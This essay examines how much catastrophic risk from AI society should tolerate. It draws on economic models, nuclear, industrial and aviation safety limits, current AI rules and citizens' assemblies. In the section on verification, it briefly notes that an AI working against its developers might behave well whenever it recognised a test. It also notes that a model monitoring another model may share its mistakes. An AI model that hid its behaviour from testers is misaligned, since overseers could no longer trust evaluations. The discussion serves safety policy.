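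The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of whether the people at risk have agreed. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that a patient normally decides whether to have surgery. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, but doesn't settle who that should be.

The people who make the decisions may accept much more risk than a planner acting for everyone would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of governments and AI companies are unusually tolerant of existential risk, and suggest logarithmic utility as a partial approximation of this tolerance. By their figures, replacing the baseline planner with such a leader would raise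 the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%.

### Buying safety with delay

A risk can pass the break-even test and still be worth avoiding, because the test compares using AI now with never using it. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, and to apply calculations like his only then. In his second model, with γ at 2 and AI bringing 10% growth, a 3% risk passes the test, but a five-year delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk to about 2.3% or less.

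A delay loses far more years of life if AI would end ageing, because people who die in the meantime miss out on centuries. Most of SARA's respondents supported a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe meant extinction, launching immediately would give people an average of 1,330 more years of life under Bostrom's simple assumptions, compared with about 1,090 with the delay, since more than a fifth of people would die while waiting. The delay would give people longer lives on average only if AI added less than about ten years to their remaining lifespans.

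Bostrom recommends delay when the starting risk is high and safety research is making progress. If researchers can cut the risk by 10% of its current level each year, he would wait about eight months at a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years at 50%. With a 3% discount rate, the waits lengthen to 2.6 and 11.3 years. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, but if it is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the danger is extreme.

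He suggests that developers should often move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He argues that researchers would learn much faster by studying the actual system. The plan works only if developers can contain the system while studying it and competitors don't deploy theirs first. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

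The best length of a pause is also easy to miscalculate. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that the code had failed to find the best overall choice and that, once it was fixed, pausing was the best choice in some of the model's cases.

Bostrom warns that, in practice, a pause could increase the danger by moving research to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could also advance abruptly once the pause ended. A pause that only moved the work elsewhere would have the drawbacks of delay without the reduction in risk that makes delay worthwhile.

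## How have regulators turned tolerance into numerical limits?

For nuclear power stations, factories and airliners, regulators have mostly set safety limits by comparison with how often people already die from other causes. They have rarely set limits by weighing consumption or years of life against survival, as Jones and Bostrom do. The limits are often too small to check by counting deaths, so regulators have also had to decide what counts as evidence that a reactor or an aircraft meets them.

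### American nuclear power

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living near the plant should be at most 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the nearby population's cancer risk from all other causes.

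At the time, roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans died in an accident each year and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The goals therefore allowed a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for accidents and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

The NRC used everyday risks as the baseline and let the public comment in writing and at workshops, but no calculation leads to the 0.1% figure. Many industry commenters thought 1% was more appropriate, which would have made both limits ten times looser. The NRC kept 0.1% after a two-year evaluation.

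Engineers estimate a nuclear plant's risk with probabilistic safety analysis. They list the faults that could start an accident, work out how likely each safety system is to fail, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a release of radiation. Regulators often check the result against an intermediate target, such as a maximum yearly chance of a large release, instead of estimating deaths. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety limits whose author used a language model for research, gives this target as 1 in 100,000 for the United States and 1 in 10 million for France and Russia. If those figures are right, the US limit is 100 times higher than the French and Russian limits.

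The American goals aren't binding, but the NRC says they influenced other decisions, mainly through its guidelines for analysing safety changes at existing plants. Both goals concern the risk to an average person living nearby, so they are no stricter for a plant beside a large city, where one accident could kill far more people.

### British industry

British regulators gave public opinion a more explicit role. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines that the public, experts and Parliament could debate. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988. It invited comments, published all of them, and revised the document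 in 1992 after an inquiry into the Hinkley Point station had examined it.

HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it properly. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE set three yearly levels for one person's risk of death:

- **1 in 1,000** is the most a worker should have to tolerate. HSE found that this was about the highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, such as miners at the coalface or roofworkers. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it.
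- **1 in 10,000** is the most that a large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public. HSE simply divided the workers' limit by ten, and noted that the answer happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.
- **1 in a million** is broadly acceptable. It is about the risk of being electrocuted at home, which hardly anyone changes their behaviour to avoid.

This is close to Starr's method of inferring tolerance from the risks people already run, and it has the same weakness. A roofworker may put up with a risk of 1 in 1,000 because he needs the wages. The factor of ten for the public is a judgement too. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could achieve it. The benchmark therefore reflected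 what engineers could build as well as what people would tolerate.

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a barrier would prevent one death, on average, over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values preventing that death at £2 million. The operator would probably have to build the barrier if it cost £3 million, but not if it cost £100 million.

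In practice, this duty constrains risk more than the limits do. HSE acknowledged in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the approach to all industries, that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000 a year, a twentieth of the limit. Meeting a numerical target is also only part of showing compliance. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a new British reactor design, compares the calculated risks with targets at the broadly acceptable level. Under HSE's guidance, meeting those targets supports the case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but the applicant still has to make the rest of the case.

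HSE derived its limits from death rates and then asked for comments, but it never asked a representative sample of the public to choose a limit. The draft of the 2001 document drew more than 150 responses, many of them joint replies from interested groups, and most were favourable. HSE left the final weighing of nuclear power's risks and benefits to Parliament and the public.

### One in a billion

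Aviation regulators set their best-known limit with less public involvement. The guidance for large airliners from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows a failure to be less likely the worse its effects are:

| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour, approximately |
|---|---|
| Major: discomfort, possibly injuries, and a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
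| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so it is not comparable with a passenger's 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Engineers derived it from the accident record. According to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. Roughly 10% of them involved aircraft systems, or about four per 10 million hours, and the engineers aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident on an airliner and divided the target equally among them, which gave each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

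Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, gives a different starting figure of one serious accident per million hours. By that account, the target for systems only matched the existing accident rate, whereas by Vertical's it was a fourfold improvement. Both accounts assume a round number of 100 failures, and neither mentions asking passengers what they would tolerate. When the FAA later had the rule reviewed, it published a notice telling the public that an advisory committee would do the work. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the rule's numerical limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

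No manufacturer could demonstrate by flying that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3 billion hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log only 90 million hours.

The FAA therefore relies on design rules as well as calculation. A manufacturer must assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft would survive. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if the manufacturer can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one. It also generally doesn't consider a calculation enough on its own to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable.

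For aircraft systems that are too complex to test in every possible state, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned series of checks for errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The checks become more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe.

### Why the limit falls as the death toll rises

Regulators use an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents may kill *N* or more people, because a limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict how many people one accident may kill. HSE based its version on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. After safety improvements there, the chance of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports on Canvey, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 2001 HSE proposed that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single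 industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

Larger accidents need a lower frequency limit just to keep expected deaths from rising. If 50 deaths are tolerable once in 5,000 years, then 500 deaths once in 50,000 years gives the same average toll. Many people would want large accidents to be rarer still, because a disaster can also make land unusable, overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in government. Some regulators have therefore made the permitted frequency fall with the square of the death toll, as in Dutch planning rules for hazardous sites. The table applies both methods to HSE's figure.

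| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit if expected deaths stay the same | Yearly limit if it falls with the square of the toll |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

HSE did not propose anything like the figures in the last row. Even the looser one is 8,000 times stricter than Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

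Regulators had good reasons not to extend the curves that far. HSE based its criterion on industrial sites, where the number of people living nearby limits the death toll, and warned that it might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Setting a curve also requires at least one risk that society has considered and judged just tolerable, as ministers did for Canvey, and nobody has made such a judgement about extinction. HSE also said there were no generally agreed weights for some kinds of harm, including irreversible effects on future generations, of which extinction is the most extreme.

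HSE also believed that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". A regulator couldn't apply this literally to extinction, because almost any research in biology or computing could conceivably lead to disaster. Someone would still have to choose a probability low enough to ignore.

### What AI rules require

None of the main AI rules sets a tolerated probability of catastrophe. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign it must assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

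For each risk, the code requires the provider to state and justify the criteria it will use to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The provider must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. It must also leave a safety margin, and may not proceed if the risk does not meet these criteria. Companies therefore choose their own limits under the code, whereas HSE set the limit and left companies to show that they met it.

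California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion for industrial sites also starts at about 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, while the California law uses the word "material" instead of a numerical probability.

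New York's legislature came closer to setting a limit in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill didn't specify what probability would be unreasonable, and the governor later agreed to sign a version modelled more closely on California's law.

Company frameworks mostly set limits on capabilities, and each company chose its own thresholds. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" similarly, and Anthropic has also tied stronger safeguards to particular capabilities.

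No leading AI company is known to have published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, but some companies' frameworks set percentages for other things. In its August 2025 framework, for example, xAI said that a model being tested should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons. To convert that rate into a risk of mass death, someone would need to know how many people make such requests in earnest and how much the answers help them.

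### From a risk limit to a capability limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should set limits on risk as well as on capabilities. A risk limit might cap how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Risk limits are more directly tied to what people care about than capability limits are, but risk is much harder to estimate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions.

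Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. Suppose also that 200 people a year would try, and that a very capable model would give each of them a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be about 2%, or 2,000 times the limit. A company could release the model only if its safeguards stopped at least 99.95% of the attempts. A weaker model that gave each person a 1-in-20-million chance would just meet the limit without safeguards, so its capability would be the limit for an unprotected model.

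The calculation shows why a company might accept one capability and refuse another, and it lets outsiders challenge the assumptions. If 2,000 people would try instead of 200, the safeguards would have to stop 99.995% of attempts. A company that set only a capability limit would also be assuming some number of attackers, but outsiders couldn't see that number.

Koessler and colleagues also want regulators to explore risk limits, because they consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them. They think the limits should influence decisions more directly if estimates of AI risk become more reliable.

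*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach, in which a developer first decides how much risk to tolerate and then translates that tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold might be a score on a test of hacking skill, and the other the level of security that must be in place once a model reaches that score. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues, by comparison with other industries, that the tolerated risk of extinction should be considerably lower than that of a skyscraper collapsing. It doesn't propose a number, however, and treats caution as more important than perfectly calibrated estimates.

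### Can anyone verify such small probabilities?

One objection to a numerical limit is that nobody could show that an AI system meets it, because the forecasts are unreliable and there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

Verification is imperfect for nuclear power too. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and operator. The original calculations showed an accident to be about 13 times as likely at one plant, Watts Bar, as at the other. Some recalculation reduced the difference to twofold. The group also says that a backup shutdown system at some American reactors has been much less reliable in practice than calculated.

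HSE dealt with this kind of uncertainty by adding a margin. In 1988, its engineers calculated that a plant had about a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an uncontrolled release. They couldn't quantify some causes, especially operators misunderstanding what a reactor is doing, as at Three Mile Island. HSE concluded that good design could keep these causes from raising the probability of a large release more than tenfold, and put the true figure between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

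That method works only if engineers understand most of the ways a system can fail. They have failure rates for pumps and valves, but not for AI systems that pursue the wrong goal or deceive their developers. A tenfold margin for the unknown part would be arbitrary if almost all of the risk were unknown. So the objection is right that a calculated probability such as 1 in 10 million for an AI catastrophe would deserve little trust.

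A limit could still be useful, because showing that a system exceeds a limit can be much easier than showing that it complies. If a company's own best estimate is that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't need a precise figure to refuse permission, because the estimate would have to be a hundred times too high for the model to comply. A company that knew this would have a strong reason to report a lower number. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against a rule that calls for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

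Regulators can reduce that temptation by testing whatever parts of the argument they can. In the example of the epidemic, nobody can observe a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, but testers can try to get past the safeguards. If 6,000 realistic attempts all failed, the testers could be about 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 99.95% of attempts like those. Real attackers may find methods that the testers didn't think of, and the number of attackers would still be a guess. Testing is also weaker for loss of control, because an AI system that worked against its developers might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

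Regulators could also borrow aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. An AI company would have to assume that each safeguard fails in turn and show that another would still prevent disaster. If it used one copy of a model to monitor another, it would struggle to show that the two were independent, because both might make the same mistake, which the FAA's reasoning would treat as a single failure.

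## Which policy decisions belong to forecasts, and which to the public?

The usual answer is that experts estimate a risk and the public, or the people it elects, decide whether to accept it. The best-known American version is in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a National Research Council committee on toxic chemicals. Congress requested the study after years of bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde.

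The committee called the first task risk assessment, which uses factual evidence to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It called the second risk management, in which an agency weighs its options based on that assessment and on engineering, social, economic and political concerns. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct in their reasoning. But it rejected proposals to move risk assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other.

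The committee also recognised that risk assessment involves choices that the evidence can't settle. For example, data on a chemical often come from high doses, so estimating the effect of a low dose means choosing a mathematical model. The committee recommended that agencies agree on such choices in advance and follow the same guidelines, instead of arguing about them in every case. AI forecasts could use similar guidelines. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate was three times the median, and an agency that had already chosen between them couldn't later pick whichever suited it.

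In 1996 a second committee went further in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, arguing that agencies should involve citizens from the beginning because experts working alone may answer the wrong question. The US Environmental Protection Agency had spent $6 million reassessing the dangers of dioxin, drawing on an estimated $1 billion of research, but scientists still disagreed about how strongly it causes cancer. Agreement would have settled little for people living near a proposed incinerator, who would also breathe many other chemicals and might ask why their neighbourhood should take another toxic site. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the government studied whether a nuclear waste store would leak, while many opponents wanted to know why a region without nuclear power plants should take the waste, or whether anyone needed a permanent store yet.

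An AI regulator could make the same mistake by commissioning forecasts of extinction when people also want to know who would profit from the risk, or whether anyone needs the system yet.

The 1996 National Academies committee didn't want this much consultation for every hazard. It noted that the public trusts the institutions responsible for airline safety, although few passengers understand the technology. It also acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples of public deliberation, and that success had no clear definition. Its evidence that experts can overlook what matters is therefore stronger than its evidence that deliberation leads to better decisions.

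### Values in the evidence

No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb test wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

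Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of reaching a wrong conclusion from uncertain evidence. Heather Douglas extended the idea to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study counted different numbers of tumours, and someone had to decide how to classify the borderline cases. People who test AI systems face similar choices. Suppose a model gives partly useful advice on making a virus in 3 of 100 trials. The tester must decide whether to call it dangerous, which may delay a harmless product, or safe, which may help to cause an epidemic.

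The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Isaac Levi objected that deciding how to act involves values, but deciding what to believe need not. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's defenders, including Douglas, have refuted neither objection. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, also denies that Rudner showed that scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

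On the other side, *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly based on how they have to report their results. Suppose a minister asks a forecaster to describe a risk as either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and the forecaster's view falls between the two. "Unlikely" may cause needless alarm and "very unlikely" may cause complacency, so the forecaster has to consider which would be worse.

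Jeffrey's reply works well for a single forecast, because someone can put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% without deciding whether 3% is too much. It works less well for a study that collects forecasts. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, had to decide how much financial damage counts as catastrophic. Researchers can limit the influence of such choices by publishing every answer and explaining their definitions, so others can redo the calculation. The argument from inductive risk doesn't mean the public should estimate probabilities, because a vote can't change whether a model can design a virus.

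### Mistakes or values?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks governments should be wary of following public fears. In *Misfearing* (2006), he says people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He blames bounded rationality, the limits on people's time, information and attention that make them rely on mental shortcuts.

One result is probability neglect, in which people frightened by an outcome give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, which is less than 50% more money to avoid a risk 99 times as high. Sunstein wants experts to correct such errors with cost-benefit analysis. The polls on AI give him some support, since Americans' answers about extinction depended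 heavily on the format of the question.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who had sat on the 1983 committee, disagree with Sunstein. Their review of his work, *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic, Braman and colleagues, 2006), argues that people's beliefs about risk partly express their view of what a good society is. Someone who distrusts big business, for instance, may be quicker to believe that a factory is dangerous. The reviewers call this cultural cognition and think expert cost-benefit analysis strips these values out of the law.

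Slovic's best evidence is his work on nuclear power, which laypeople ranked as riskier than experts did because they considered more than yearly deaths. Kahan's best evidence is a later experiment on nanotechnology, which was then unfamiliar to most Americans. People who read a balanced account of it divided along cultural lines over whether its benefits outweighed its risks, but those who had read nothing did not.

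Sunstein answers that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, because people pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence their judgement of the facts. The nanotechnology result partly supports him, because two groups that draw opposite conclusions about danger from the same text can't both be right. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, reply that culture shapes experts' assessments too, and that people committed to democracy can't simply dismiss popular beliefs as errors.

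Kahan has also suggested a defence of Sunstein. His blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) argues that the language of costs and benefits helps people avoid cultural conflict. Two groups with opposed ideas of a good society can bargain over lives and dollars without having to condemn each other's way of life. This is a real advantage, but it depends on people not noticing the values in the calculation.

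For AI, much of the disagreement disappears if researchers ask separately how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk people will accept. Sunstein's evidence is a good reason not to use the American public's median answer of 15% as an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that someone who refuses a 1% risk of catastrophe is making a mistake. Probability neglect could affect that refusal too, though, since a frightened respondent might refuse a one-in-a-billion risk just as firmly.

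Cost-benefit analysis cannot replace the public's values either. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner would accept an extinction risk of 45% or 0.001%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists can try to estimate that rate from people's choices, but the calculation then depends on the public's values.

### Why the public should have a say

A surgeon needs a patient's consent even though the surgeon knows far more about the operation. The same principle should apply to a company that wants to put other people's lives at risk. But nobody can ask 8 billion people for permission, and if each had a veto, a single refusal would stop everything. Democratic approval is the usual substitute, because it gives each person a share in the decision. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for public forums on the grounds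 that the people a policy affects should help decide it. Leaving people out of decisions about AI also risks a public backlash, according to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

Accountability is another reason for the public to decide how much risk to accept. Voters can remove a government that allows a harmful product, but they can't remove a panel of forecasters. After human extinction nobody could remove the government either, so the public would have to accept or refuse the risk beforehand.

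Citizens wouldn't have to judge every case themselves. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. People who answered that way might well want to set the limit on acceptable risk and let experts apply it.

There are also good reasons to restrict the public's authority. Its answers are unstable, and SARA's aviation question and its trade implied very different limits. A government could therefore largely set the limit by choosing which question to ask.

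A national vote also leaves out most of the people at risk. Australians are about 0.3% of the world's population, and a model trained in California could kill people in every country. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) calls for a permanent way for people everywhere to take part, and describes plans for a global assembly that would start with climate change. Assemblies can already work across borders. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 EU countries, who discussed AI among other subjects and made 23 recommendations. But the EU has institutions that could act on the panel's advice, and the world as a whole has no equivalent. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours meetings in as many countries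 as possible, followed by a global assembly and ideally local referenda, but warns that there may not be enough time to organise them.

People who haven't been born can't take part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could partly account for them by setting a stricter limit on extinction risk than on the risk of other disasters with the same expected deaths.

Voting can also be unfair to a large minority. If 51% of a country accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe, they would impose it on the 49% who refused. A fixed ceiling on each person's risk, like the one British regulators use for factories, would give the minority some protection whatever the majority wanted. But the minority might instead be people who want AI developed faster, such as patients with incurable diseases, and a ceiling wouldn't help them.

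### Better ways to ask

A good survey question about risk tolerance would state the catastrophe, the period the risk covers, what people would get in return for accepting it, and what would happen if they refused. Researchers could check that respondents understood the numbers, and ask them again a month later to see whether their answers had changed. But a survey still collects quick reactions, and few people have thought about how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

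A deliberative poll gives the public time to think. Researchers survey a sample of the public, provide briefing materials, let participants discuss the subject and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers without the discussion, which helps researchers separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of events in the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. The participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care.

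With groups of this size, the national participants' final answers would have to differ from the control group's by about nine percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. For Colorado, the difference would have to be about 18 points. Researchers can detect smaller changes by comparing each person's answers before and after the discussion.

Discussion seems to make people more open to some uses of AI. In a deliberative poll reported by Stanford CDDRL, participants who learned about using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole became more supportive of these uses overall. Stanford FSI reports that participants in another Stanford project, on AI agents that carry out tasks for people, were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them if companies provided safeguards such as privacy protection and user control. Neither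 result shows that people would also accept more catastrophic risk, since a patient can see the benefits of a medical assistant and its mistakes wouldn't kill everyone.

Citizens' assemblies usually meet for longer and write their own recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, which combined a survey of 734 residents with an assembly of 40 people chosen at random. They identified five major issues and made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. In their general message, they said that AI is perhaps developing too fast for politics to keep up.

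The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* asked members of the public to rank statements about AI risks. Their top priority was to avoid relying too much on systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Misuse was the highest-ranked category of risk, but participants considered good governance more important than managing any single risk. Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. Like the Swiss assembly, the exercise shows what people want governments and companies to work on, but ranking risks doesn't establish the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept.

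A small assembly would also be unreliable for choosing a risk limit. Such groups have usually had tens or hundreds of members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the public were evenly divided over whether to accept a 1% risk, there would be about a 15% chance that at least 25 of 40 randomly chosen members started on the same side. Organisers could hold several assemblies at once, with the same briefing, and compare the limits they choose.

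The people who brief a public panel can influence its decision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a randomly selected council of 100 Americans that would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values an AI model should follow. Companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Before choosing, members would receive three months of training from materials compiled by AI experts in government and industry, so the companies whose models are at issue would help decide what the members learn.

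Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a sensible division of tasks among citizens' assemblies, specialists and officials. Assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because this work requires speed and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within bounds that an assembly had helped to set beforehand. Xiyue points to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policies. Its members started with the target, however, so the example is weaker evidence that an assembly can choose a limit.

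Legislatures would still have to make any limit binding. They can weigh it against other public needs, and voters can remove their members. Legislators also face lobbying and short election cycles, so it would help if an assembly had first published its recommendation and reasons.

### Licensing a training run

Suppose a company wants a licence to train a model much more capable than any that exists. After a citizens' assembly and a vote in parliament, the law allows a training run at most a 0.1% chance of leading to an event that kills over a million people within five years. The regulator asks five independent forecasters about the main threats. Their average answers, invented for this example, are:

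| Threat | Without safeguards | With the company's proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered epidemic | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 0.20% |
| Cyberattack | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Total, if the threats don't overlap | 2.2% | 0.29% |

The regulator can learn from the forecasts, but not from a poll or assembly, which threats matter most and how much the safeguards help. Without safeguards, an epidemic is the largest danger, but the proposed measures cut that risk by 96%. They cut the risk of losing control by only 60%, so it makes up more than two-thirds of the risk that remains. The company should probably work on reducing that risk next.

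The average hides a wide range. With safeguards, the five forecasters put the total risk at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.08%, 0.3% and 1%. The mean of 0.29% is almost three times the limit, but the median of 0.08% is below it. What the regulator should do depends on who has the burden of proof:

- If the company has to show that the run is within the limit, the regulator should refuse, because two of the five forecasters think it isn't.
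- If the regulator has to show that the run exceeds the limit, it should grant the licence, because three of the five think it complies.
- If the law tells the regulator to minimise expected deaths, the mean is the relevant figure, and the regulator should refuse unless the expected benefits are large enough.

Better knowledge of AI wouldn't settle which rule the regulator should use. That depends on whether it is worse to block a safe model or to allow a dangerous one, and Rudner made a similar argument about scientific hypotheses. It is reasonable to ask the public to decide which mistake is worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of American adults want an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. This would put the burden of proof on developers,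 while Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on the government. No developer could literally prove that a model is safe, so a law that required proof would have to define what counts.

The regulator could also ask for stronger safeguards. If these cut every forecast by two-thirds, the mean would fall just below 0.1%, although the most worried forecaster would still put the risk at 0.33%. Or it could license the run in stages, testing the model and asking the forecasters again at each one. This would provide better evidence, because a model can't be tested before it exists. But the money already spent could also make the run harder to stop. In East Liverpool, Ohio, the operator of a waste incinerator built it before the test burns that were supposed to settle whether it was safe, and some residents feared that the government could no longer refuse after so much spending, according to the National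 Academies. An AI regulator should therefore decide before training starts which test results would end the run.

Forecasters should also estimate what would happen after a refusal. If a less careful foreign company would then train a similar model with a 0.5% risk, refusing could leave everyone in more danger. The public would have to decide whether its risk limit applies to what its own companies do or to the total danger it faces. A trustworthy agreement between countries would make that choice easier. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that such an agreement requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang say that this access can't reassure a rival government as long as the companies engage the evaluators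 and define the risk limits. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

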